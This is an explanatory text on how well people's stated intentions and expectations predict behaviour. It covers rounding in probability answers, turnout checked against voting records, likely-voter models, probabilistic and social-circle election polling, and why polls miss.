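| Event within a year | Men, expected | Men, reported | Women, expected | Women, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Having no health insurance | 15% | 15% | 16% | 13% |
| Losing a job | 15% | 18% | 21% | 18% |
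| Being burgled | 16% | 5% | 17% | 3% |

The figures for insurance and jobs are close, although the second survey asked about job loss slightly differently. Burglary, the rarest of the three, was far less common than people expected. American teenagers were even further off about a rarer event, giving themselves on average a 20 per cent chance of dying before they turned 20, when the death rate was 0.4 per cent. These questions mostly concern events people don't choose, so they test whether people can use the scale more than whether they can predict their own choices. In the 1964 survey, which did ask about a choice, people underestimated their chances of buying a car.

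### Rounding, and what 50 means

People also round their answers. Manski found that they usually gave multiples of five, except near the ends of the scale, where they gave answers such as 1, 2, 98 and 99. Researchers mostly took the numbers at face value until Manski and Francesca Molinari drew attention to the problem in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (2010), using the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans. In *Tail and center rounding of probabilistic expectations in the Health and Retirement Study* (2022), Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari used later data from the same survey and found that about half of respondents gave finer answers near 0 and 100 than in the middle, while only about 5 per cent did the reverse. Each person's rounding habits were quite stable across waves of the survey, so a researcher can use someone's other answers to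 judge whether a 40 means roughly 38 to 42 or anything from 35 to 45.

People who give round numbers in surveys mostly do not attribute them to doubt. Dovern and Glas (2025), in *Uncertainty and Rounding in Expectation Surveys*, studied a German survey in which households divided 100 per cent between possible rates of inflation. In July 2024, 92 per cent of them used only multiples of five. When asked why, 41 per cent said the round numbers were what they actually expected, 24 per cent said they had wanted to simplify, and only 14 per cent said they had been uncertain. Judging by the spread of their answers, that last group was no more uncertain about inflation than other people were.

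Rounding to the nearest five moves an answer by at most 2.5 points, and in the middle of the scale many of these errors will cancel. Answers of 50 can cause a larger error. Manski found that they were more common than answers of 45 or 55, though not excessively so. Some people may say "fifty-fifty" to mean they have no idea. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 respondents answer 50 for this reason and that 10 of them go on to buy. The forecast counts them as 50 buyers, which makes it 4 percentage points too high for the whole sample. Manski suggested letting people give a range if they preferred. Someone with no idea could then answer "0 to 100", and a researcher could take any remaining 50s to mean 50.

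A range would not help much with rare acts. People with a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing something will usually round it to 0 or 1 per cent. The forecast will be ten times too high if they all say 1, and it will miss every case if they all say 0, just as it did when they answered no to a yes-or-no question.

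## Stated turnout checked against official voting records

Manski had to rely on what the class of 1972 later reported. Researchers who study voting have better evidence, because American states list who voted in each election, though not for whom, and companies combine these lists into national voter files. Researchers match survey respondents to these files to measure validated turnout, meaning voting as shown by the records.

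In *Vote Self-Prediction Hardly Predicts Who Will Vote, and Is (Misleadingly) Unbiased*, Rogers and Aida (2013) checked answers from 29,403 interviews, drawn from seven surveys before three elections, against official voting records. Many people who said they would vote did not, and many who said they would not vote did.

### The seven surveys

Five of the surveys preceded the 2008 presidential election and supplied 11,025 of the interviews. Four sampled people from a voter file, and the fifth used randomly dialled numbers. All five used landlines, and the average respondent was 57. Rogers and Aida could match 93 per cent of the interviews from the voter-file surveys to voting records, but only 54 per cent of those from the random-dialling survey, and they left out the rest.

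In New Jersey, a group trying to raise turnout called 13,278 people in the five days before the state election of November 2009. It chose Black and Hispanic voters who had voted in the 2008 presidential election but not in the 2006 midterm. Many of them were likely to skip a state election too, so their results are a poor guide to voters in general.

The last survey, for the labour federation AFL-CIO, reached 5,100 registered voters in Wisconsin in the summer of 2011, before elections on whether to remove state senators from office. The average respondent was 60, and the response rate was only 9 per cent.

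The wording also differed. New Jersey callers asked for a yes or no, while the other surveys offered several degrees of likelihood. For those surveys, the table counts "almost certain" or "definitely" as yes and "will not vote" as no, and leaves out the less firm answers.

| | President, 2008 | New Jersey, 2009 | Wisconsin, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who said yes | 9,272 | 8,798 | 4,021 |
| Share of them who did not vote | 13% | 54% | 17% |
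| People who said no | 201 | 3,149 | 473 |
| Share of them who voted | 55% | 29% | 40% |
| Turnout in the whole sample | 84% | 42% | 75% |

For people who said no in 2008, the article's text gives 54.2 per cent and its table gives 54.7, a difference of one person. The table also gives turnout in Wisconsin as 24.9 per cent, but the rows above imply 75.1, so the two numbers in the total row appear to be swapped.

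In 2008, about 1,230 people who were "almost certain" to vote stayed at home, while only 110 who had said no turned out, so the errors did not cancel. In New Jersey, fewer than half of the people who said they would vote did so. Under Manski's lower bound, at least half would have voted if they had known their own chances, and the sample is too large for chance to explain the shortfall.

A conversion rule from one of these elections would not have worked in another. Applying the 2008 turnout rates for yes, no and "don't know" to the New Jersey answers would have produced a forecast of 78 per cent turnout. Taking the answers at face value gives 66 per cent, and actual turnout was 42 per cent. A sensible pollster would not apply a rule from a presidential election to this group, but could not have detected the problem from the answers alone.

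### Why people who said no voted

Rogers and Aida considered several explanations for why some people voted after saying they would not. Some may have said no to end the call. If so, turnout should have been unusually high among people who said no, but it was lower than among those who said "50-50". This evidence is only indirect, since sincere nonvoters in the same group could have hidden the effect. People might also have failed to foresee the excitement of election day, but answers in 2008 became no more accurate as the election approached. Others may have said no to express disgust with politics, a possibility the surveys could not test.

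The high rate in 2008 does not seem typical. It comes from 201 people, many of them regular voters. In the 2024 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 Americans, only 4 per cent of the 3,564 people who said they would not vote have a record of voting, according to Marc Trussler's course text *Election Polling* (2025). So a no can be anything from very reliable to nearly worthless, depending on who is in the sample and what kind of election is coming.

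### Past voting as a rival predictor

Rogers and Aida also counted how many of two earlier elections each person had voted in. For 2008 and New Jersey, these were the previous two general elections, and for Wisconsin they were two recent elections with similar turnout.

| Earlier votes | Answer | Voted, 2008 | Voted, New Jersey | Voted, Wisconsin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Yes | 93% | 80% | 92% |
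| Both | No | 76% | 66% | 82% |
| Neither | Yes | 65% | 40% | 56% |
| Neither | No | 31% | 24% | 16% |

In all three elections, regular voters who said they would stay at home turned out more often than people with no recent votes who said they would go. Some of these groups were small, with only 70 regular voters saying in 2008 that they would stay at home. The answers still helped predict turnout, because among people with the same voting history, those who said they would vote did so more often.

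In 2008, stated intentions explained 4.0 per cent of the variation in turnout and past voting explained 10.8 per cent, in models that also included age and gender. Together they explained 12.3 per cent. Past voting also explained more than stated intentions in Wisconsin (18.1 per cent against 13.6) and New Jersey (5.5 per cent against 3.5). A narrower gap is to be expected in New Jersey, where the callers had selected people with similar voting records.

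An outside view forecasts what a person will do from their past behaviour, or from the behaviour of similar people, rather than from what they say. People might predict better if they took this view of themselves. To test this, the Wisconsin callers asked a random half of respondents whether they had voted in that April's state Supreme Court election before asking about the coming one. The other half got the questions in the opposite order. About 80 per cent of people remembered correctly whether they had voted in April, so most had the information. But the order made almost no difference to accuracy. Predictions were correct for 80.4 per cent of those asked about April first and 80.3 per cent of the others. Either people were already thinking of their past voting when they predicted, or they gave it too little weight even after a reminder.

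### A correct total with the wrong voters

A pollster needs to know who will vote as well as how many. In a hypothetical survey of 500 older and 500 younger people, 300 in each group say they will vote, but 350 of the older people and 250 of the younger people do. The survey predicts the total turnout of 600 correctly but underestimates older people's share of the voters.

| Group | Say they will vote | Vote | Support candidate A |
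|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 300 | 350 | 60% |
| Younger | 300 | 250 | 40% |
| Total | 600 | 600 | |

The errors cancel in the total, as they did for new cars in 1948, so the turnout forecast is exactly right. But a forecast of the result based on stated intentions would be a tie, and candidate A wins by more than three points.

Rogers and Aida found errors of this kind in 2008. Among people who voted, 58 per cent had registered as Democrats or Republicans, compared with 42 per cent of those who did not vote. This difference almost disappeared when people were grouped by stated intention, with 56 per cent registered among those who said they would vote and 55.5 per cent among those who said they would not. People without a party, Black people and younger people were more likely than others to say they would vote and then not do so.

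Inaccurate answers about turnout did little practical damage in 2008 because 84 per cent of the sample voted, so the people who said they would vote could not differ much from those who did. The risk is greater when turnout is low. Pew Research Center's *Can Likely Voter Models Be Improved?* (2016) gives an example from the 2014 elections to the US House of Representatives. In September, registered voters favoured the Democrats by 42 per cent to 38. But 73 per cent of the Republicans' supporters went on to vote, compared with 61 per cent of the Democrats'. Those who voted had favoured the Republicans in September by 44 per cent to 41.

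### Judging how people say yes

Callers may notice doubt that doesn't show in a written answer. In *Unacquainted callers can predict which citizens will vote*, Rogers, ten Brinke and Carney (2016) asked callers to rate how likely each person was to vote, from 0 to 100 per cent, immediately after a very short conversation. The first study, during the 2009 New Jersey campaign, covered 4,463 people who said they would vote, but only 47 per cent did. People rated at 100 were nearly twice as likely to vote as people rated at 0, 26 per cent of whom voted.

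In the second study, before the 2010 election for governor of Texas, 38 per cent of the 2,049 people who said they would vote did so. The callers' ratings again helped to identify who voted, even after the researchers took account of age, race, gender and earlier voting. Among the 695 people who said they would not vote, the ratings did not detectably help to identify those who did.

In the Texas recordings, people who sounded uncertain or insecure to the assistants who listened, or who paused before answering, were less likely to vote. Callers had noticed these signs when judging who would vote. They also thought people who sounded tense or nervous were less likely to vote, although this was unrelated to turnout, and they overlooked the link between turnout and fillers such as "um".

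These ratings were informative but would not have helped much in separating voters from non-voters. In New Jersey, a statistical model based on them correctly classified 58.5 per cent of the people who had said yes, while assuming that none of them would vote would have been correct for 53 per cent. In Texas, the corresponding figures were 64 and 62 per cent. The ratings were also poorly calibrated, since about a quarter of the people rated as having no chance of voting did vote.

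### Likely-voter models

Pollsters have known since at least the 1950s that they can't count everyone who says they will vote. They use a likely-voter model, a rule for deciding which respondents to count as voters or how much weight to give each one. Paul Perry of Gallup developed the best-known set of questions in the 1950s and 1960s. In Pew's seven-question version, respondents say whether they will vote, rate their chance of voting on a ten-point scale, and report how much they have thought about the election and how closely they follow public affairs. They also report how often they vote, whether they voted in the last presidential election, and whether they have ever voted in their local precinct. Certain answers, such as a 9 or 10 for the chance of voting, earn one point each, so scores run from 0 to 7.

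In the traditional cutoff method, the pollster estimates turnout and keeps that share of the sample, starting with the highest scores. In Pew's survey of 2,424 registered voters in 2014, 48 per cent scored 7 and 15 per cent scored 6. With expected turnout of 60 per cent, everyone who scored 7 counts as a voter, and each person who scored 6 counts as 0.8 of a voter to supply the remaining 12 points. The method excludes everyone who scored 5 or less, although they made up 22 per cent of the people who voted.

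The alternative is a conversion rule that weights each person by their estimated probability of voting. The pollster fits it to data from an earlier election with validated turnout. The rule keeps unlikely voters in the forecast but, like any conversion rule, may not hold at the next election.

Pew compared 16 versions of these methods. It measured each version against the pre-election preferences of the people who went on to vote, who favoured the Republicans by 3 points, so that later changes of mind would not count as errors about turnout. The table shows the Republican (R) or Democratic (D) lead under the main versions, with and without official records of voting in 2010 and 2012. The random forest is a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees.

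| Method | Cutoff | Cutoff, with records | Weights | Weights, with records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points for the seven questions | Tie | R +1 | – | – |
| Logistic regression | D +2 | R +2 | D +2 | Tie |
| Random forest | R +1 | R +6 | R +1 | R +3 |

The choice between cutoffs and weights made no difference until Pew added the voting records. The records moved the forecast closer to the benchmark in four of the five comparisons and farther from it in the fifth. Adding demographic and political questions instead of records improved the logistic regression's forecast, which became a 2-point Republican lead, but it moved the random forest's forecasts to leads of 6 and 7 points.

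The cutoff method is also sensitive to the turnout estimate. With the points system, assuming that 60 per cent of registered voters would vote produced a tie, 50 per cent produced a 3-point Republican lead and 45 per cent a 5-point lead. The 3-point lead matches the benchmark, but only because of a second mistake, which was to assume 50 per cent turnout in a sample where 63 per cent had voted. Surveys attract people who are interested in politics, so even a pollster who predicted national turnout exactly would not know where to put the cutoff.

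Pew's comparison favoured the regressions and random forests because it fitted them on turnout in the same election they were supposed to predict. Rentsch, Schaffner and Gross (2020), in *The Elusive Likely Voter*, used surveys from several elections since 2008. They concluded that weighting respondents by a model that combines Perry's questions with demographics could make the error from likely-voter models negligible.

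### Tests on the 2024 election

Trussler fitted models on the 2012, 2016 and 2020 presidential elections and applied them to 2024, as a pollster would have to. With only sex, race and age, 73 per cent of the people classed as likely voters voted, as did 41 per cent of the rest. Adding education and voter registration changed these figures to 93 and 6 per cent. Most of the gain came from registration, but part of it may be an artefact of how records were matched. If the registration data came from the same voter-file match as turnout, anyone the match missed would be recorded as both unregistered and not voting, which would make the model look more accurate than it is.

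*An Evaluation of the 2024 General Election Polls* (2025), by a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research, compared firms' published polls. Among the 39 firms that answered its questionnaire, those using voter records or models with several variables had somewhat smaller errors than those relying on people's stated likelihood of voting. Firms that gave each respondent a probability also did better than those that sorted people into voters and nonvoters. The firms differed in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison of methods on the same respondents.

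Pollsters could not tell from past voting records who would change their habits in 2024. AAPOR found that most polls assumed an electorate much like 2020's. But turnout rose in counties that had backed Donald Trump and fell in those that had backed Joe Biden, and many polls underestimated how many 2024 voters had not voted in 2020.

Even the direction of the correction can change. In the Cooperative Election Study, 40 per cent of voters in 2014 approved of the Democratic president, compared with 45 per cent of nonvoters. In 2024, again under a Democratic president, 43 per cent of voters approved, compared with 36 per cent of nonvoters. A pollster who had learned from 2014 that a stricter cutoff favours the Republicans would have been wrong to expect the same in 2024.

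More complex statistical methods have not solved this problem. *A Unified Bayesian Model for Voter Turnout Estimation* (2026) combines surveys with census counts and official turnout to estimate how many people in each group voted. The improvements over existing methods were modest and depended on the model's assumptions. Because the model needs official turnout figures, it is mainly useful for analysing past elections.

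### Voters missing from the records

All these comparisons depend on matching respondents to the right voting record. In *Measuring Voter Registration and Turnout in Surveys*, Berent, Krosnick and Lupia (2016) argue that the usual methods fail to find the records of many registered people. Researchers who treat an unmatched person as a nonvoter then underestimate turnout among their respondents. Their estimate may still be close to official turnout, because surveys also attract too many voters and the two errors could offset each other. Among respondents whose records the researchers found, reports of having voted were extremely accurate, which suggests that lying is not the main problem.

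Ansolabehere and Hersh (2012), in *Validation*, argue instead that voter files have become much better and that most discrepancies come from people who misreport. Pew's data fit both accounts. In its sample, 75 per cent said afterwards that they had voted, but only 63 per cent had a record of it. Those without a record had moved house more recently than the confirmed voters, and people who move are both harder to find in the files and less likely to vote.

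The objection seriously weakens some of the figures from 2024. Of the people who told the Cooperative Election Study that they would definitely vote, 68 per cent have a record of voting. Among those who said they had already voted, only 78 per cent do. If all the early voters were telling the truth, and the match missed the same share of voters in both groups, about 87 per cent of the people who said "definitely" voted. The true figure could be anywhere between 68 and 87 per cent, depending on how many of the early voters were lying.

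Rogers and Aida's results are less vulnerable to errors in matching respondents to voting records, because six of their seven surveys took people's names from a voter file. Outdated records could still have hidden some votes, which would exaggerate the number of people who said they would vote but didn't. Missing records could not explain the people who said they wouldn't vote but did, because a missing record can only make a voter look like a nonvoter.

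The advantage of past voting is harder to defend, because a person with a faulty record may seem to have skipped both the earlier elections and the current one. In Pew's data, people with a record of voting in 2010 were 48 percentage points more likely than others to have a record of voting in 2014. When Pew used people's own reports of voting in 2014 instead, the gap was still 34 points. In Wisconsin, people's memory of whether they had voted in the April election explained 13.8 per cent of the variation in turnout, barely more than the 13.6 per cent explained by their stated intentions. That memory was a crude measure of past behaviour, because it covered only one election and was wrong for a fifth of respondents. Still, past voting probably has a much smaller advantage over stated intentions when pollsters have to ask about it instead of looking it up.

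## Asking voters for percentages, and asking them about other people

A likely-voter model estimates each respondent's chance of voting, but a pollster can also ask respondents to estimate it themselves, along with their chance of choosing each candidate, instead of sorting them into voters and nonvoters or decided and undecided. Delavande and Manski (2010), in *Probabilistic Polling and Voting in the 2008 Presidential Election*, reported the first large trial of such questions in a presidential election.

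### From percentages to votes

They used the American Life Panel, an internet survey run by the research organisation RAND. Every two weeks from early August 2008, members gave the percent chance that they would vote for president, and then the chances that, if they did vote, they would choose Barack Obama, John McCain or someone else.

Someone with an 80 per cent chance of voting, and a 60 per cent chance of choosing Obama if they vote, counts as 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 of a vote for Obama. If McCain is the only alternative, the same person counts as 0.32 of a vote for McCain, and the remaining 0.20 is the chance of not voting. A second person is certain to vote and has a 30 per cent chance of choosing Obama. Together the two should cast 1.8 votes, 0.78 of them for Obama, so his forecast share is 43 per cent. A plain average of 60 and 30 would give 45 per cent, because it ignores the second person's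 greater chance of voting.

The panel also answered the usual verbal questions, so Delavande and Manski could compare those answers with the percentages. The table shows the answers about turnout from mid-September and what the same people said after the election.

| Verbal answer | People | Average stated chance of voting | Middle half of stated chances | Said afterwards they had voted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
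| Definitely vote | 1,211 | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Probably vote | 151 | 73% | 50–90% | 75% |
| Probably not vote | 39 | 23% | 10–40% | 23% |
| Definitely not vote | 73 | 3% | 0% | 5% |

The percentages were very well calibrated, and they showed how wide a range of chances "probably" can cover. But the test was easy, because about 90 per cent of the panel said they had voted, compared with national turnout of about 62 per cent, and nobody checked their reports against official records. Delavande and Manski think the panel mostly attracted people who vote, but that some members probably said they had voted when they had not.

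The answers about candidates were nearly as accurate. Among people who said in September that there was a 50 per cent chance they would choose Obama, and who went on to vote, 53 per cent chose him. Among those who put the chance at 21 to 30 per cent, 23 per cent did. The main exception was a group of 31 people who put it at 70 to 79 per cent. All of those who voted chose him. About 78 per cent of answers showed little doubt, at 10 per cent or below or 90 per cent or above, and a verbal question does almost as well for the people who gave them.

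To measure how much asking for percentages improves prediction, Delavande and Manski used each kind of answer to predict whether a voter would choose Obama. The table gives the root mean square error, which is the typical size of the error. Giving every voter an even chance would produce an error of 0.5, and perfect prediction would produce an error of 0.

| Answers used | Early August | Mid-September | Late October |
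|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal only | 0.240 | 0.213 | 0.140 |
| Percentages only | 0.223 | 0.215 | 0.157 |
| Both | 0.221 | 0.205 | 0.136 |

Percentages predicted better in August, when more people were unsure, and verbal answers predicted better just before the election. Adding percentages to the verbal answers cut the error by 8 per cent in August and 3 per cent in October. These gains are small and may be slightly overstated, because Delavande and Manski fitted the predictions on the same people they tested them on. Everyone answered the percentage questions first, which could have affected their verbal answers.

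Asking the same people again helped more. Adding the August answers to the September ones reduced the error from 0.205 to 0.191, while age, sex, race and education added almost nothing. Of the 867 people who answered in all seven rounds, only 86 gave answers on both sides of 50 per cent or stayed at 50. A campaign could have used these repeated answers to find most of the people whose vote was still open. Verbal answers repeated over seven rounds identified the committed voters about equally well.

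### The poll that had Trump ahead

In 2012 a team at RAND used the questions in a public poll that it updated daily. Other pollsters dismissed the poll as an outlier because it gave Obama a substantial lead over Mitt Romney. By the team's own account in USC Schaeffer's *The Woes of Collecting Public Opinion*, it ended up closest to the result.

The team then moved to the University of Southern California (USC) and ran the poll again in 2016 with the Los Angeles Times. About 4,500 people took part at least once, according to documentation from USC Dornsife (2017), the college that ran it. The team invited a seventh of the panel each day and published an average of the past week's answers. The poll was an outlier again, this time because it consistently showed Donald Trump ahead.

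The poll's final figures were 47 per cent for Trump and 44 per cent for Hillary Clinton. It forecast the national vote, which Clinton won by 48 per cent to 46, so it missed the margin by about five points. Several polls that had Clinton winning were closer. Trump won the presidency, however, and later praised the poll for getting it right.

The Los Angeles Times' *Today, Trump said the L.A.Times poll ‘did a great job. Shocking...’* (2017) explains that the USC team traced most of the miss to the sample. The panel drew people equally from the country's ZIP codes, but a rural ZIP code usually has fewer residents than an urban one, so the panel had too many rural people. Pollsters can normally remove such a bias by weighting the sample to match the population on age, sex, race and so on. In 2016 that failed because rural voters favoured Trump more than city dwellers of the same age, sex and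 race. When USC Dornsife reweighted the final poll to the right rural share, Clinton led by one point.

Some critics instead blamed the poll's weighting of people by how they said they had voted in 2012. If some of Romney's voters wrongly remembered voting for Obama, this weighting would count those who remembered voting for Romney too heavily. Jill Darling, the survey's director, replied in Data Skeptic's *Everything I’ve learned about the USC/L.A. Times poll* that dropping this weight and also correcting the rural share would have greatly overstated Clinton's vote. The economist Ernie Tedeschi, who had reweighted the poll during the campaign, warned that anyone can find the right weights once they know the result. His warning also applies to the rural explanation, although that explanation rests on a sampling flaw that anyone could have found before the election.

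Either way, the poll's error does not seem to have come from the percentages people gave. Galesic, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2018), in *Asking about social circles improves election predictions*, followed 1,263 panel members from August until after the election. Among those who voted, the chance of having voted for Trump was about 0.97 times the chance they had stated the week before, plus 3 percentage points, so someone who had said 50 per cent had about a 52 per cent chance. The poll overstated Trump's support in the country even though panel members, if anything, slightly understated their own support for him.

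A poll can be wrong even if every respondent states an accurate probability, because its sample may not match the electorate. Suppose a fifth of voters are rural, and 65 per cent of them support a candidate, compared with 45 per cent of other voters. The candidate will get 49 per cent of the vote, but a poll whose sample is 30 per cent rural will show 51 per cent.

Percentages can therefore fix errors that come from the form of the answer. Wavering voters can express their uncertainty, and the pollster does not have to guess a turnout cutoff. Percentages do not correct for an unrepresentative sample, or for news that sways many voters after the last interview. They also do not stop people from hiding their views, since a supporter who is embarrassed by a candidate can give a false percentage as easily as name a different candidate.

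### Who people think will win

Pollsters can also ask respondents to predict the election result instead of their own vote. (A tester could similarly ask an AI model how such models generally behave.) In *Forecasting Elections*, Rothschild and Wolfers (2012) compared the two approaches using the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey that asked the same people whom they would vote for and who they thought would win their state.

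Rothschild and Wolfers had data on 345 state contests in ten presidential elections between 1952 and 2008. The candidate most people expected to win did so in 81 per cent of the contests, while the candidate most people intended to vote for won in 69 per cent. After they adjusted both measures for the small samples, forecasts of vote shares based on expectations missed by 4.2 percentage points on average, compared with 5.6 for intentions. They also fitted their formulas without the 2008 data and then tested them on that election. Forecasts based on expectations were still more accurate, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

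The average state sample had only 38 people, and expectations help most when samples are small. Rothschild and Wolfers estimated that a typical person's impression of the vote share in their state is wrong by about 15 points. With errors of that size, if the Democrat is heading for 55 per cent of the vote, 63 per cent of people will expect a Democratic win. A lead of 63 to 37 is much easier to detect than one of 55 to 45. In a random sample of 38, a majority will expect the right winner about 95 per cent of the time, but a majority will intend to vote for that winner only about 73 per cent of the time.

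A poll asking 11 randomly chosen voters how they would vote would also typically be wrong by about 15 points, because 0.5/√11 is 0.15. Each respondent therefore seems to provide as much information as a small poll. Friends tend to vote alike, so Rothschild and Wolfers raised the number and concluded that people answer as if they had polled twenty friends.

The step from 11 to 20 is hard to accept. Rothschild and Wolfers's own data suggest that slightly less than half of the variation in votes is between social circles. When friends vote that much alike, a poll of one circle can't be much more informative than a poll of two randomly chosen voters, however many friends it includes. People must therefore be correcting for the way their friends lean, which another version of the model allows for, or drawing on other knowledge, such as how their state usually votes.

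The advantage of asking people who they expect to win is less certain with larger samples. In the 15 national elections from 1952 to 2008, most respondents expected the right winner 12 times and intended to vote for the winner 11 times. Rothschild and Wolfers also collected polls from several countries, most with around 1,000 respondents. The rows that exclude Australia are calculated from their figures.

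| Time before the election | Polls | Expected winner won | Leader in voting intentions won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 90 days | 338 | 83% | 76% |
| Same, without Australia | 302 | 83% | 80% |
| 91 to 180 days | 91 | 74% | 56% |
| Same, without Australia | 70 | 76% | 63% |
| More than 180 days | 205 | 48% | 63% |
| Same, without Australia | 119 | 65% | 61% |

Excluding Australian polls, expectations did somewhat better at every distance from the election, most clearly between three and six months out. With the Australian polls included, expectations did better in the last six months but no better than a coin toss before that. The Australian polls account for more than half of the advantage in the last 90 days and all of the disadvantage in the earliest polls. They come from only two or three elections in each period, so a public that misjudged one race could count as dozens of failures.

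People's expectations are also biased towards the outcome they want. In *Candidate preferences and expectations of election outcomes* (2012), a study of the American Life Panel, committed supporters of opposing candidates regularly differed by 20 to 30 percentage points on each candidate's chance of winning. Pollsters can subtract this bias if they know its size. Rothschild and Wolfers forecast state results from the expectations of Republican supporters alone, with an average error of 4.8 points, compared with 5.4 for forecasts from the full sample's voting intentions. However, they estimated the correction from the same elections they were forecasting, so, like other conversion rules, it might not hold in the next election.

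A harder problem arises when everyone relies on the same forecast. Pooling impressions works because people make different mistakes, and a shared source makes their mistakes more alike. In the last week of the 2016 campaign, the USC panel gave Clinton a 53 per cent chance of winning and Trump 43 per cent, even though it had too many Trump supporters. Galesic and colleagues suspect that its members were repeating the media's forecasts.

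### How friends will vote

Galesic's group therefore asked respondents about people they actually knew, namely the friends, family, colleagues and other acquaintances they had been in touch with during the past month. Respondents estimated what percentage of these people would vote, and what percentage of those voters would choose each candidate. The researchers put the questions to two American samples in 2016, the USC panel and one run by the research firm GfK, and to a French sample before the 2017 presidential election.

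The table gives errors in percentage points for questions about people's own votes and about their social circles.

| Survey | Average error per candidate, own vote | Average error per candidate, circle | Error in lead, own vote | Error in lead, circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, GfK | 3.3 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 4.4 |
| United States, USC | 2.3 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| France, first round | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
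| France, second round | 4.2 | 1.9 | 8.4 | 3.9 |

In France the answers about friends were more accurate on both measures. In the United States they gave more accurate vote shares on average, but a larger error in Clinton's lead over Trump in both surveys. The lead is usually what people want to know in a two-candidate race. The GfK average improved largely because people overstated their own support for minor candidates, at 11 per cent when the result was 6, while their answers about friends almost matched the result.

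Galesic and colleagues put more weight on the state results. Answers to the circle question predicted the right winner in 9 of 11 swing states in the GfK survey and 8 in the USC survey, compared with 5 and 7 for people's own intentions. The USC result may partly reflect the panel's excess of Trump supporters, which would favour correct predictions in states that Trump unexpectedly won. That can't explain the GfK result, since GfK's circle answers leaned towards Clinton nationally. But 11 states with a few dozen respondents in each provide only limited evidence. Across all states, averages of ordinary polls were right 90 per cent of the time, while the circle question was right no more than 77 per cent of the time in either survey.

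One proposed reason for the method's success is that each respondent reports on many people, which makes the sample larger in effect. The standard errors in the GfK survey are consistent with this. For Clinton's share, the standard error was 1.22 points when respondents reported their own intentions and 0.78 when they reported on their social circles, about the reduction expected from a sample 2.4 times as large. The gain is modest, as one would expect if friends vote alike. A larger effective sample also reduces only random error, so if a panel has too many rural members, their answers will probably cover too many rural friends as well. In the USC panel, answers about social circles had smaller standard errors than answers about members' own intentions, but they gave a less accurate estimate of Clinton's lead over Trump.

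Another possible reason is that people find it easier to report a friend's embarrassing choice than to admit their own. The French turnout figures fit this idea. Before the first round, 90 per cent of respondents said they would vote, but they expected only 75 per cent of their friends to do so, and the actual figure was 76. However, the figures would look the same if people who answer political surveys vote more than their friends do. Galesic and colleagues did not test the two explanations against each other.

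The answers about friends also helped to predict how individuals would vote. Among USC panel members with the same stated chance of voting for Trump, those who said their circles contained 20 percentage points more Trump voters were about 3 points more likely to vote for him. Their predictions of who would win did not improve the forecast. Friends may have changed some people's minds, or people's descriptions of their friends may have reflected their own leanings.

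Later trials have also been mixed. Bruine de Bruin, Galesic and colleagues (2022) found in *Asking about Social Circles Improves Election Predictions Even with Many Political Parties* that the circle question predicted the results better than the ordinary one in two elections with many parties, where keeping track of friends' choices should be harder. Soon after the 2020 American election, before the final count, Galesic reported that questions about friends and about the expected winner in each state had both largely outperformed the traditional question and an average of polls. Yet both had suggested that Trump might narrowly win the Electoral College, which he lost. The poll had too few people in each state for reliable state forecasts, though the two questions still produced smaller errors in the state margins, on average, than people's own intentions did.

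## Why election polls miss

The USC poll missed in 2016 mainly because of who was in its sample. Polls can also miss by chance, because the pollster misjudges who will vote, or because people hide their choice or change it. Survey researchers call the combined effect total survey error. The margin of error that pollsters publish covers only the error due to chance.

### What the margin of error leaves out

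If a pollster interviews 1,000 randomly chosen voters in an evenly divided electorate, a candidate's share will typically be wrong by about 1.6 percentage points. The published margin of error is about twice that, 3.1 points either way, and should include the true share 19 times out of 20. In a two-candidate race, the error in the lead is double the error in the share, because each extra point for one candidate comes off the other. The same miss can therefore be reported as 2 points in a study that uses the share and 4 in one that uses the lead.

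Interviewing more people reduces sampling error but not nonresponse bias. Suppose a race is tied, and 10 per cent of one candidate's supporters agree to take part in a poll, compared with 9 per cent of the other's. On average, the poll will show a lead of about five points for the candidate with the more willing supporters, whether it has 1,000 respondents or 100,000.

Weighting by age, sex and race may not correct this, just as it did not correct the USC poll's excess of rural people. It also tends to increase random error. Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues (2018), in *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, found that pollsters often leave this increase out of the margin of error, although the standard errors of some leading polls should be about 30 per cent larger.

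The margin of error also doesn't account for pollsters counting the wrong people as voters, or for respondents answering untruthfully or not doing what they said they would.

### Actual errors in 4,221 polls

Shirani-Mehr's group measured the total error by comparing 4,221 polls with the results of 608 American state-level elections for president, senator and governor between 1998 and 2014. All the polls came from the last three weeks of the campaign. The typical error in a candidate's share was 3.5 points, about twice what most published margins of error imply.

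| Office | Typical error in share | Expected from sampling alone | Results inside the 95% margin | Average shared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senator | 3.7 | 2.0 | 73% | 2.1 |
| Governor | 3.9 | 2.1 | 74% | 2.3 |
| President | 2.5 | 2.0 | 88% | 1.2 |

In races for senator and governor, the result fell outside the polls' margin of error about one time in four, when it should have done so one time in 20. Presidential polls may have done better because turnout is easier to predict in those elections, or because pollsters spend more on them.

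Late changes of mind do not seem to explain much of the error, because polls taken a month before the election were about as accurate as polls taken a week before.

The last column shows the shared error, which pushes all the polls of one contest in the same direction. To check that this error was real, the researchers simulated polls with no shared error but twice the normal random variation. Averages of the simulated polls were much closer to the results than averages of the real polls, especially in races for senator and governor. Unusually noisy polls therefore could not explain the misses.

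Pollsters share errors because they work in similar ways. They struggle to reach the same kinds of people and use similar rules to predict who will vote, so a surprise in turnout affects all of them. It also affects polls of different contests. In states with more than one race, polls that overstated support for the Republican for senator tended to overstate it for the Republican for president or governor too, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.50.

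These errors favoured neither party over the whole period, and they did not grow as the share of people who agreed to take part in surveys fell from 36 per cent in 1998 to 9 per cent in 2012. The researchers suggest that weighting dealt with the worst effects of nonresponse but did little about uncertain turnout.

### Why averaging helps only so much

Averaging many polls removes most of the random error but leaves the error that the polls share. The table shows this effect for polls of 1,000 people with a typical shared error of 2 points. The two kinds of error are independent, so the total error is the square root of the sum of their squares.

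| Polls averaged | Random error | Shared error | Typical miss in share |
|---|---|---|---|
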